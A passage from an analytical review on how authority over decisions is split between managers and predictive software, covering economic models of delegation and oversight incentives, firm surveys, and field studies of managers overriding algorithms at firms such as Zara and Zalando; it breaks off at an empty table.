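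In Aghion and Tirole's original model, subordinates show more initiative under an overloaded superior because they know she will leave them alone. Software does not become overloaded in this way, so a firm that wants the same initiative from a manager has to limit the software's interference deliberately, for instance by granting the manager the right to decide.

### An example with numbers

Let the effort cost be e²/2, so that g′(e) is simply e, and let B = b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The manager's favourite is then nearly as good for the firm as the best candidate, while he himself cares a good deal about getting his favourite. The payoffs come out as follows:

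| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Firm's payoff | Manager's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| E = 0.5, system decides | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| E = 0.5, manager decides | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.531 |
| E = 0.95, system decides | 0.050 | 0.952 | 0.476 |
| E = 0.95, manager decides | 0.525 | 0.924 | 0.613 |

A free system that finds the best candidate half the time makes this firm worse off, whether the manager or the system decides. If the manager had kept up his full effort, letting the system decide would have raised the firm's payoff from 0.90 to 0.95. But his drop in effort lowers the payoff by 0.225, far more than the 0.05 the system could have added.

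If the firm has the system, the manager should decide when E is below 0.875, and the system should decide when E is above that. But the firm does best without the system until E is about 0.889, so if it can choose freely, it should never give this manager both the system and the authority to decide.

The working paper prints a different condition for this cost function, under which the system should decide as long as αβ is at most 1. As αβ can never exceed 1, the manager would never decide, which the figures for E = 0.5 contradict. The error seems to come from turning the ratio of the two effort levels upside down. The payoffs themselves imply that, when α is larger than β, the system should decide if

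E > (2α − 1 − αβ)/(α − β).

Correcting the ratio also reverses a remark in the paper about how effort costs affect the choice. The case for letting the system decide is stronger when the manager's effort responds less to incentives, because giving him authority then does little to motivate him.

The example is unfavourable to the system in one respect. Without a system, the manager always finds out which candidate he prefers, which leaves little for a system to add. If the cost of effort doubles from e²/2 to e², he finds out only half the time, and the firm gets 0.45 without a system. With a system at E = 0.5, the firm gets 0.6125 if the system decides and 0.65 if the manager does. The system is now worth having, but the manager should still make the final decision until E reaches 0.875.

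The table also shows that at E = 0.95, the firm gains less than 0.03 by letting the system decide, while the manager loses almost 0.14. Athey and colleagues assume that he stays in the job regardless. But Aghion and Tirole point out that people accept lower wages for work in which they make the decisions that matter to them, so a firm that took authority away from the manager might have to raise his wage by more than it gained.

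### Four types of system

Athey and colleagues sort systems by who should have authority and by whether the firm wants the best system available. A replacement system has authority and should be as good as possible, because E is close to 1 and the person's effort hardly matters. An augmentation system should also be as good as possible, but the person keeps authority because the system is still fairly weak, the person's aims are close to the firm's, and better predictions don't discourage effort. The version of the example with doubled effort costs fits this description up to E = 0.875.

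In the remaining types, the system has authority but is unreliable, and the firm deliberately makes it worse than it could be so that the employee keeps looking for good options in case the system fails. This requires an employee whose aims differ from the firm's but whose effort responds strongly. It doesn't work with our cost function, because the firm's payoff first falls and then rises as E increases. The firm should therefore have either no system or the best one it can get.

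With an antagonistic system, the person has authority and the firm biases the system towards options he particularly dislikes, so he works harder to avoid depending on it. In the original example with E = 0.5, suppose half of the system's successful searches now yield a candidate worth 0.8 to the firm and nothing to the manager. The manager's effort rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The firm's payoff rises from 0.80 to about 0.84, which is still less than the 0.90 it would get by switching the system off.

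Few firms seem likely to buy a system and then deliberately make it worse, and staff who found out would presumably resent it. The useful warning for purchasing departments is that comparing systems only by accuracy, on cases where nobody can respond to the systems, may lead them to choose one that lowers the firm's profit.

### What the model leaves out

Athey and colleagues assume that a successful search by the system finds what the firm really wants. They acknowledge that giving a system the right objective is hard, but a wrong objective is difficult to see in their equations because a manager who disagrees with the system simply has a lower α. If he disagrees because he has noticed that the system is pursuing the wrong objective, overruling him makes matters worse.

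A model with only one employee does not describe the many organisations that pass a decision along a chain. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe Zhong's model of such chains. Each member of the chain may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. If the right action is clear and only its execution can go wrong, whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last.

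Suppose a system corrects 80% of the wrong decisions it receives but spoils 10% of the right ones, while a manager corrects 60% and spoils 5%. The ratio of the correction rate to the spoiling rate is 8 for the system and 12 for the manager. If 30% of decisions start out wrong, about 9.6% remain wrong when the manager goes last and 11.6% when the system does, even though the system catches more errors. Hadfield and Koh expect people to keep the last decision for now, but the model doesn't guarantee this, and a system that spoiled fewer right decisions would go last. They also warn that copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes in many places at once, a risk that a model of a single vacancy can't show.

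Everyone in the model knows E, but a real firm has to estimate it, and the estimate may go out of date. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, therefore lets the system's share of authority vary with the evidence about its reliability. If the system has a weight of a quarter and proposes a price of 60, while the firm's established method gives 80, the firm charges 75. The weight depends mainly on the system's record and the risks involved, not on its stated confidence.

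In Dixon's simulations, this policy outperformed five simpler ones when the system was fragile, improving or good, but a simple rule that stayed close to the established method did best when the system was persistently poor. The comparison favoured the policy because it measured success by the objective that the policy was built to maximise. The method also suits prices and investments better than appointments, because an applicant must be either hired or rejected. It doesn't account for how staff respond when their influence rises and falls.

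The model also covers only a single period, so it leaves out the later effects of automation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people learn to check difficult work by first doing routine work. A firm that automates its junior jobs may save money this year but have nobody who can supervise the system in ten years. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect experienced staff to turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them, because it is in their individual interest.

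Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that staff without authority may be less helpful than that. An employee always gains from having a better-informed superior if he can overrule her, but he may prefer to keep her uninformed if she can overrule him. In our first example, a manager with authority always gains from a better system. When E is below 0.5, a manager without authority is better off if the system gets worse, so he has no reason to help train it. A firm that wants its managers' knowledge in the data may therefore have to let them keep authority longer than the one-period calculation implies.

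The payoffs don't include the applicants' interests. Athey and colleagues mention a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender, but in their model this matters only because it lowers α and so costs the firm money. Counting the applicants' losses might strengthen or weaken the case for the system, depending on whether the system or the manager treats them worse. Hadfield and Koh raise a related question about what counts as an error when the harm falls on other people. A firm soon notices a bad hire but may never learn that it rejected a good applicant, so it can sincerely believe that its system is 95% reliable.

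### When checking is the scarce resource

The manager in Athey and colleagues' model looks for his own candidate and doesn't check the system's, although firms usually mean checking when they refer to human review. Several models from 2025 and 2026 deal with checking. In the most general, by Catalini and colleagues, computing power keeps driving down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so more and more tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms still have a private incentive to automate these tasks, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk. This argument is theoretical, and how fast checking costs fall in practice is an open question.

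People may reasonably skip checking a system's answer when the effort outweighs the expected gain. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept the system's answer or work out her own, which takes effort. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time and the system 85%, and a right answer is worth €20 to her. Working it out herself gains her €1 on average. If avoiding the effort is worth more than €1 to her, she accepts the system's answer even though she knows her own would be more likely to be right.

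*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result. In the main model, the benefit of delegating is proportional to how often she does it, so she delegates everything if delegating benefits her at all. A small change in the system or in her own skill can therefore move her abruptly from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it without checking. Adding a cost that rises with the amount of delegation makes the change gradual, so we shouldn't expect a sudden jump in every workplace.

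A better system can do harm here as well. In their standard example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the system 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to her and 26 more to her employer. Suppose that doing the task takes effort worth 1.2 to her, and that she is too poor at spotting the system's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating would save her 1.2 but lose her 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so she does the work herself. If the system improves to 68%, delegating loses her only 14 × 0.07 = 0.98, so she hands everything over and her employer's success rate falls from 75% to 68%.

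The effect is stronger if she overestimates the system. But a worker who is good at spotting errors may become more valuable to her employer, since she can delegate and still catch mistakes. Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to records of doctors reading chest X-rays. The doctor they use as an illustration got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone. With the system's help, the doctor got 15 completely right and took about a third less time. That fits the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they don't present it as a test.

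Paying people for correct results is a poor way to motivate them to oversee a system once its errors are rare. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it as the rising cost of motivating people to oversee systems that seldom fail. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

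Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, and suppose that a worker who makes effort e catches an error with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2. If she earns R for each correct result, extra effort pays her only when there is an error to catch, so she chooses e = Rp. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must set R at 5 if the system errs once in ten tasks, at 50 if it errs once in a hundred and at 500 if it errs once in a thousand. Nearly all of that money goes to her for results that the system got right without her. More elaborate formulas, including bonuses based on random spot checks, may make the required payment rise more slowly as errors become rarer, but Yin and colleagues show that no payment based only on the accuracy of the results can stop the rise.

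Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors. If the employer puts a wrong answer into 5% of tasks and pays the worker 10 for each one she corrects, she again chooses e = 0.5, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per task, however good the system becomes.

Whether even this is worth paying depends on how much errors cost and how often they occur. If each uncaught error costs the employer 100 and the system errs once in a hundred tasks, catching half the errors saves 0.50 per task, which justifies a bonus of 0.25 but not a payment of about 50. At one error in a thousand, the saving is only 0.05, and an employer who counts only its own losses would do better to stop the checking. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or workers will learn to recognise them and relax the rest of the time. The employer must also know the right answer to each planted task, which is feasible for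 labelling images or checking invoices but much harder for choosing between two plausible job applicants.

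## Surveys of where authority sits in firms that use predictive data

The economic models can favour either the manager or the system, depending on numbers that outsiders rarely know. Surveys give some idea of what firms have done. Researchers survey hundreds or thousands of workplaces about the software they use and the decisions their managers may make, then check whether the two are correlated. In the largest survey of this kind, American factories that relied more on predictive data left fewer decisions to their plant managers, but surveys of other software have found the reverse.

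### American factories

Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, used confidential US Census data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. Predictive analytics here means using past and current data to forecast outcomes such as demand, defects and machine use. It spread considerably between the two years, and plants used it most if they were young, belonged to professionally managed firms, had educated workers or operated in stable industries.

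Labro and colleagues measured delegation by how much authority a plant had over three groups of decisions. The Kenan Institute's summary of the research, *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, lists them as staffing (hiring, promotion and pay), marketing (advertising, pricing and new products) and capital spending. A plant manager who can hire a welder or change a price without asking headquarters has more delegated authority than one who can't.

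Labro and colleagues found that greater use of predictive analytics was associated with less delegation to plant managers. The result could have gone either way, because detailed, up-to-date data about a plant is most useful to someone who can act on it at once, but is also easy to send to headquarters. Labro explains that the data substitutes for the plant manager's private information, which had been the reason for delegating to her. Headquarters could forecast demand and adjust prices, advertising and the product range without the manager's knowledge of the market. It could also forecast how many people a plant would need, and so centralise hiring, promotion and pay.

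According to an earlier version of the study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), headquarters also decided which data to gather for the forecasts, and this too was associated with less delegation. If headquarters has a plant record machine hours and orders but not why customers return goods, the forecast will miss a reason why sales are about to fall. The plant manager may know that reason but no longer sets the price.

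Performance pay became stronger as plant managers lost authority, although Labro and colleagues had expected it to weaken, presumably because there is less point in rewarding managers for decisions they don't make. Targets became more accurate and more forward-looking, and firms tied bonuses and promotions more closely to meeting them. Firms were also more likely to dismiss or reassign managers who underperformed, and they spent less on plant management. The number of factory workers changed little, but plants used more part-time and temporary staff with irregular hours.

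A plant manager may therefore be held more strictly accountable for results she controls less. Labro points out that better data lets a firm set more precise goals, and a manager might well prefer a precise target to a guess. But if headquarters overestimates demand, it may set both the price and her sales target too high. She could then lose her bonus because of a mistake she had no authority to correct.

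These findings concern formal authority, and real authority may have moved differently. A questionnaire at Zara would have recorded no change when the pricing software arrived, because the country managers kept the right to set prices. A survey could also record a centralisation that made no difference to what anyone bought, if headquarters took over the right to approve new machines but then approved whatever the plant manager asked for. We can't tell from the Census data how common either case is. Still, the right to hire or set prices matters even to a manager who seldom departs from the forecast, because she can use it when the forecast is plainly wrong.

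### Cause and productivity

Firms that adopted predictive analytics may have centralised for some other reason. When a large group buys a family firm, for example, it may introduce forecasting software and tighter control from head office in the same year. Comparing the same plant in 2010 and 2015 rules out fixed differences between plants, such as location, as the explanation, but it does not rule out a change of owner.

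Labro and colleagues tried to deal with this by using government requirements that made some plants collect more data. Such requirements don't arise from a head office's wish for control. Their results held up. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, though it isn't conclusive. A firm that has to report to a regulator may supervise its plants more closely to avoid a fine, and that would centralise decisions even if nobody used the data to forecast anything.

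In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) study productivity by relying on a similar government requirement. They worked with the Census Bureau on a survey of more than 30,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that used predictive analytics were on average 1 to 3% more productive than plants that didn't, equivalent to $464,000 to $918,000 in extra sales a year from the same inputs. The improvement came only after adoption and was larger in plants that used predictions more often.

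The average is misleading, however, because plants gained almost nothing unless they also had at least one of a large stock of information technology, educated employees, production designed for a steady flow, or strong management, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure either by a plant's practices or by how many managers it has. This result can't test the idea that people work less hard once they have a good system, since a plant might also gain nothing because nobody there knew how to use a forecast.

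The role of managers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper is hard to reconcile with Labro and colleagues' finding that spending on plant management fell. Both could be true if many firms cut managers after adopting analytics while those that kept them gained the most. The two teams also measure different things, since a firm can spend less on management without having fewer managers if it hires lower-paid ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper was still a draft marked preliminary in 2021, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference.

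Labro told the Kenan Institute that centralisation had so far worked out well for the firms because efficiency improved, but the efficiency gains alone don't show this. Firms that used more predictive analytics became more efficient and also centralised, but they might have gained even more by giving the forecasts to plant managers and letting them decide. To find out, we would need to compare adopters that centralised with similar adopters that didn't.

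More than 70% of plants already used some predictive analytics in 2010, but the average plant used it only slightly more often than once a year. The term covers older statistical methods as well as machine learning, and in many plants it may have meant little more than an annual sales forecast.

### Knowing and asking

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that computers move authority in two directions. In their examples, ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they couldn't reach their governments in time, and better communications have taken most of that authority away. Better access to medical information, however, has allowed nurses to diagnose complaints that used to require a doctor.

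Their argument builds on Luis Garicano's theory of hierarchies, in which people at the bottom handle common problems and pass rare ones up. A firm can train a plant manager to handle a kind of problem herself, or it can have her ask headquarters each time. If the problem comes up f times a year, asking costs h each time and the knowledge costs a per year, training her pays when

f > a/h.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the knowledge costs €500 and asking costs €100 each time. She should learn to handle any problem that arises more than five times a year. If new software halves the cost of knowing to €250, she should handle everything that arises three times or more, so authority moves down to her. If better communications halve the cost of asking to €50, she should handle only what arises more than ten times, so authority moves up to headquarters. If both costs halve, the threshold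 stays at five and authority does not move.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. They interviewed plant managers about investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing, including how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They used a commercial database to identify which technologies each firm had. They treated enterprise resource planning (ERP), which combines a firm's records of orders, stocks, staff and finance in one system, as making it easier to get information. They treated internal data networks, or intranets, as making it easier to ask others.

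Both predictions held. In a comparison that included both technologies, plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in plants with ERP and about 0.19 less in plants with an intranet. (A standard deviation measures how widely plants typically differ.) The number of computers per worker had no clear relationship with autonomy, which makes sense if computers make it easier both to find information and to ask others.

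Plants that used design and manufacturing software tended to give production workers more autonomy, and their managers had more direct reports. But few workers had much authority. Workers mostly set their own pace in 11% of plants and mostly decided who did which task in 12%.

Bloom and colleagues consider the effects substantial. They calculate that raising the share of firms with ERP from 34% to about 54% would go with a rise of 0.038 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy, the same rise as with a 38% increase in the proportion of graduates. But 0.038 standard deviations is small, and the comparison perhaps mainly shows that graduates make little difference to autonomy either.

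To test for a causal effect, they used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP supplier SAP has its headquarters. In continental Europe, firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not its competitors', so the pattern probably wasn't just due to firms near Walldorf being better run. They estimated from this that SAP's software raised autonomy by nearly 1.8 standard deviations, about nine times the simple estimate for ERP, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be close to zero. They suggest that the simple estimate was too low, either because of errors in the data or because decentralised firms find it hard to agree on a shared database. Distance also predicts adoption less strongly than they would like, as they acknowledge, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

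### How both can be right

Labro and colleagues found that predictive analytics moves authority up the hierarchy, and Bloom and colleagues found that enterprise resource planning (ERP) moves it down. The two studies covered largely the same decisions (hiring, prices or marketing, new products and investment), so the choice of decisions can't explain the difference. It is more likely that the two technologies give information to different people.

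At a plant that makes radiators, an ERP system may show the manager the group's orders and finances, so she can judge whether a €50,000 press is affordable without consulting headquarters. A demand forecast may show headquarters how many radiators the plant will sell next quarter at each price, so headquarters no longer has to consult her. Both results fit Aghion and Tirole's idea that control follows information, provided that we ask who receives the information and not just how much the software produces.

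The technology doesn't automatically have this effect. Headquarters can read ERP records too, and a firm can give a plant manager the forecast and let her set the price. Bloom and colleagues assume only that ERP does more to help people find information themselves than to help them ask others. The studies also cover different periods. Bloom and colleagues' technology data runs from 2000 to 2006, and firms may have learned to use central databases for closer control after that.

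A study of Swiss firms suggests that authority can move down the hierarchy even when firms use software to manage people. For *HR-Analytics*, Lehmann (2026) surveyed nearly 500 firms about their use of staff data, which ranged from simple charts to algorithmic management. One use was to find out whether people who worked a lot of overtime were more likely to resign. After adjusting for size, industry, strategy and other differences, he found that firms with such tools delegated more. Top executives passed strategic decisions to middle managers, and staff without management duties made more of the day-to-day decisions. Most of the effect came from decisions about investment, planning work and defining tasks.

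Lehmann identifies three ways in which predictive tools can affect delegation. If the tools make it easier to see whether employees act in the firm's interest, the firm can safely give them more discretion. If local staff learn more from the tools than headquarters does, that also favours delegation, but the effect reverses when headquarters learns more. If the tools automate decisions, employees lose discretion. Lehmann thinks Labro and colleagues got a different result because they studied a different type of technology. He advises firms that want to strengthen their employees' authority to share the data with them quickly and not to automate decisions fully.

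The first of these effects is only partly reassuring, because firms give employees more discretion when they can monitor them more easily. In an earlier version, *HR analytics* (2024), Lehmann concluded that Swiss firms were not using these tools to create the dystopian workplace that people associate with digital Taylorism. Data on decision rights can't establish that, because an employee may be free to plan her own week while software times every task in it.

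### How common the tools are

*Algorithmic management in the workplace*, by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), is based on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The researchers asked mid-level managers whether their firms used any of fifteen tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary by the international organisation that ran the survey, gives these results for firms with at least one tool:

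- United States: 90%
- France, Germany, Italy and Spain: 79% on average
- Japan: 40%

These figures are high partly because the definition includes tools that collect data on workers without processing it, such as a program that only records working hours. The broad definition does less to explain why more than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the tools. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools for instructing workers and 67% for monitoring them, but only 35% had tools for evaluating them. Across all six countries, firms more often used software to reward good work (23%) than to punish poor work (14%).

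Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more autonomy. In Labro and colleagues' study, plant managers had less authority, but both findings could be true. A manager who no longer needs a supervisor's report before changing a rota may feel freer even if headquarters has taken over pay and hiring. She may also feel free because she rarely disagrees with the software's recommendations. Among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. Some of these managers may be unable to make good use of their formal autonomy.

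In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 42% already used artificial intelligence or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. Of the firms already using these tools, 36% monitored performance or productivity with them and 30% used them for logistics, planning and scheduling. These figures don't mean that use has fallen since the OECD's survey, because the Eurobarometer left out the largest companies and managers may not think of a time-recording program as algorithmic management unless they see it on a list.

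*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, a Social Europe commentary in favour of stronger workers' rights, cites the 42% as evidence that such systems are quickly becoming an ordinary part of management. They may well be heading that way, but most of the users described their use as limited and experimental, and 49% of the firms said they didn't trust automated systems with decisions about staff.

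The Eurobarometer also roughly indicates how often firms let software act alone. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 90% of firms said people make the decisions and that 2% used fully automated systems. The Brussels Times describes the 2% as a share of decisions, which may differ from the share of firms because some firms automate many more decisions than others. On either reading, the figure doesn't measure how often firms let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) act without approval. The survey's definition covers systems with and without artificial intelligence, whether they make decisions or only recommend them, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026).

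The 90% figure is even harder to interpret, because a firm whose managers approve every proposed rota without opening it could truthfully answer that people make its decisions.

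## Field experiments and company records on managers who override the system

Surveys can show who has the right to reject a system's output, but not whether rejecting it helps. To measure that, researchers need to know what happened after each decision, and preferably what would have happened if the system had decided. Some companies have given researchers access to their records, and a few have blocked a random selection of their employees' overrides. In most of these studies, letting people override the system freely did not benefit the company on average. Some overrides were clearly profitable, however, so the practical problem is to tell the good ones from the bad.

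### Exceptions to a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms spent several weeks training new workers, but half left within 99 days. To find people who would stay, the firms bought an online test with questions about skills, personality and situations at work. An algorithm built from earlier workers' answers and later performance rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

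The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it at the same location. NBER, the research bureau that circulated the paper, reports in its 2016 summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, that people hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. The revised paper of 2017 estimates just over 25%, or about 14% if we count only workers who had already left. Any of these gains would mean that the ratings contained useful information.

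Managers still often went against the recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues count one exception for each green applicant passed over when a manager hires a yellow one, and for each green or yellow applicant passed over when she hires a red one. They then divide the total by the most exceptions she could have made. Suppose she has ten green and ten yellow applicants for five jobs, and hires four greens and one yellow. She has passed over six greens, which makes six exceptions. The most she could have made is 50, by hiring five yellows, so her exception rate is 12%. The average in the study was 22%.

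Hoffman and colleagues test whether exceptions reflect private information or mistakes by looking at the results of many exceptions together. A manager who wants exactly what the firm wants will pick a yellow applicant over a green one only if she has learned something, perhaps in an interview, that makes the yellow applicant the better choice. If all managers were like her, those who made more exceptions would be those who had learned more, and their recruits would stay longer. But a manager may also make many exceptions because he favours applicants who share his hobbies or overrates his ability to read people, and his recruits will leave sooner. If managers who make more exceptions have recruits who leave sooner, private information can't be the whole explanation.

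Managers who made more exceptions tended to hire worse recruits. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm where every manager's exception rate was at the 10th percentile than at one where every manager's was at the 90th.

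Other explanations are possible. The records don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green had turned the job down looks like an exception. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. A manager might also have made exceptions in months when the greens were unusually weak. To check this, the researchers found applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows whom the manager had preferred to them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

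Hoffman and colleagues had figures for output per hour for about a quarter of the recruits, and in these data managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people. The managers therefore do not seem to have been giving up long stays in exchange for faster workers.

The study is careful, but it didn't assign managers' exception rates at random, and managers who often ignore a test may differ in other ways. The method also measures only the net effect of a manager's exceptions. A manager who is right about three yellow-rated applicants and wrong about five will look much like one who knows nothing, though the firm would do better to keep her three good exceptions than to forbid all eight. These managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions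 may be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork.

### The old rule behind the overrides

Zara's records give some idea of what managers were thinking, which the hiring records don't. After a successful trial of its pricing software in 2008, the company expected its country managers to follow the recommendations willingly, since their pay rose with revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in the winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and only 46.4% in countries where a franchise did. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut that season was zero, and the median actual cut was about 20%.

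The managers were still following their old rule of cutting a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The longer the stock would last at the current rate of sale, the more likely they were to reject the recommendation, and the further they moved from it. They had also been used to merging price levels quickly, which left fewer prices to set. When there were more price levels to manage, the managers of Zara's own shops rejected recommendations more often, while franchise managers rejected them slightly less often, perhaps because they left the harder work to the software. Overloaded managers can therefore go back to a familiar rule, whereas Aghion and Tirole's model might lead us to expect them to leave real authority to the system.

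Zara changed the software's display in two stages to get managers to accept more of its recommendations. In the 2011 summer sale, the software began to show the figure it was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no detectable effect on franchise managers. A manager can't judge from the score alone whether she is doing well. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's own score for the same week and product group a year earlier. Franchise managers' acceptance rate then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own shops, from a baseline of 46.4% in 2010.

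Zara changed everyone's screen at once, so this comparison assumes that acceptance among franchise managers would otherwise have changed as it did among the other managers, who had helped to develop the software. Acceptance rose by about 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by nearly 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme figures to be less extreme the next time they are measured.

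Accepting more recommendations also does not prove that the decisions were better. Revenue improved as acceptance rose between 2010 and 2013, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not estimate what individual overrides had cost. Their case against the managers rests on the earlier trial and on how closely the overrides followed a rule that was not designed to maximise revenue. The case is reasonable, but an experiment that blocked overrides and measured the effect on revenue would provide stronger evidence.

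Overrides can also prevent a company from finding out whether its system works. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) describes an algorithm for choosing the products in vending machines. It raised revenue in simulations but not in a field experiment, because workers on average didn't follow it. They were more willing to follow it once it took account of their own forecasts.

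BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* relays a similar account from Business Insider's unnamed sources. Warehouse managers distrusted an algorithm's staffing recommendations, especially when they feared having too few people, and found loopholes to add hours. Amazon then seemed to have trouble improving the algorithm. If managers always add two people to the recommended ten, the company never sees how ten would have done, so it can't tell whether the managers were right to add more.

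### Changing the decision or changing the forecast

Car parts are a good test of managers' knowledge because a retailer stocks thousands of them, some with barely any sales history. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment in which a car-parts retailer let its merchants, the staff in charge of the product range, override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

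A likely reason is that old sales records are a poor guide to demand for a new part. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its water pump fails, before many of the pumps have sold. For a part that the shops have stocked for ten years, the data probably already include most of what she knows.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result overall. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The merchants adjusted the demand forecasts that the system's inventory algorithm used, rather than replacing the system's decisions.

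The difference may matter a good deal. When a merchant corrects a forecast, she contributes what she knows about demand, and the algorithm weighs it against the cost of holding stock. If she overrides the decision instead, she has to do both herself, and may be good at only one. But nobody has yet compared the two arrangements using the same products, staff and software, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the opposite results.

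Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix gives a condition for an adjustment to help, which also explains how someone with real knowledge can make a forecast worse. Let ε be the system's error and η the merchant's adjustment. Assuming that she doesn't shift the forecasts up or down on average, her changes make them more accurate only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

The left side is negative when she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The right side grows with the size of her changes, because every change adds noise.

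Suppose, with invented figures, that the system's forecast is 10 units too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, and that the merchant moves every forecast by 10. A move in the right direction removes the error, and a move in the wrong direction doubles it to 20. Forecasters usually square errors so that large ones count for more, and on that measure she must be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the system. If she moves each forecast by only 5, she must be right more than 62.5% of the time. A merchant who is right 70% of the time therefore knows something useful, but she improves the forecasts only if she moves them by 5 rather than 10.

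The merchants in the experiment easily met the condition. Their changes added about 2,360 to the variance of the forecast errors and removed about 4,130. The 24 merchants had 17,476 products between them. The 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in profit, and the top 20% for 97%. The merchants slightly reduced profit in a few low-margin groups. On these figures, the chain could have asked them to review only the top 20% and kept nearly all the benefit.

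The merchants' knowledge of new products again reduced errors. Their adjustments cut the average squared error by more than half for the 521 growing products, but barely changed it for the other 16,955. Among those established products, the merchants still increased profit on the high-margin half, which supports Kesavan and colleagues' point that accuracy and profit differ. An error of ten units costs far more on some parts than on others.

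### Blocking overrides by predicted quality

A company has to decide which overrides to allow before it can see their results, so Zalando tried to predict the results of overrides. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekly process in which people and two software systems determine the price of a product.

1. A forecasting model predicts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts.
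2. An optimiser picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. It also has to respect guardrails, such as a limit on how far a price may move in a week.
3. A category manager, who knows one part of the range well, sees the resulting price and may propose a bigger discount, but not a smaller one. Her discount applies in every country, whereas the optimiser's can differ between them.

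Pricing managers then approve the proposals for each country. They may approve thousands of products in one batch, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. They therefore have almost no real authority over any particular price, despite having full formal authority over it. At the time of the study, overridden prices made up about 7% of all daily prices but accounted for about 15% of revenue.

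Huelden and colleagues predicted the quality of an override by comparing the software's forecast of the profit margin at the manager's price with its forecast at its own price. The first experiment used the worse half of the overrides by this measure, covering about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers blocked a random selection of these for 15 days without the category managers' knowledge. The second experiment drew on the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the researchers blocked every override in a randomly selected group, regardless of its predicted quality.

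The table gives the effect of blocking on the products that managers had tried to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
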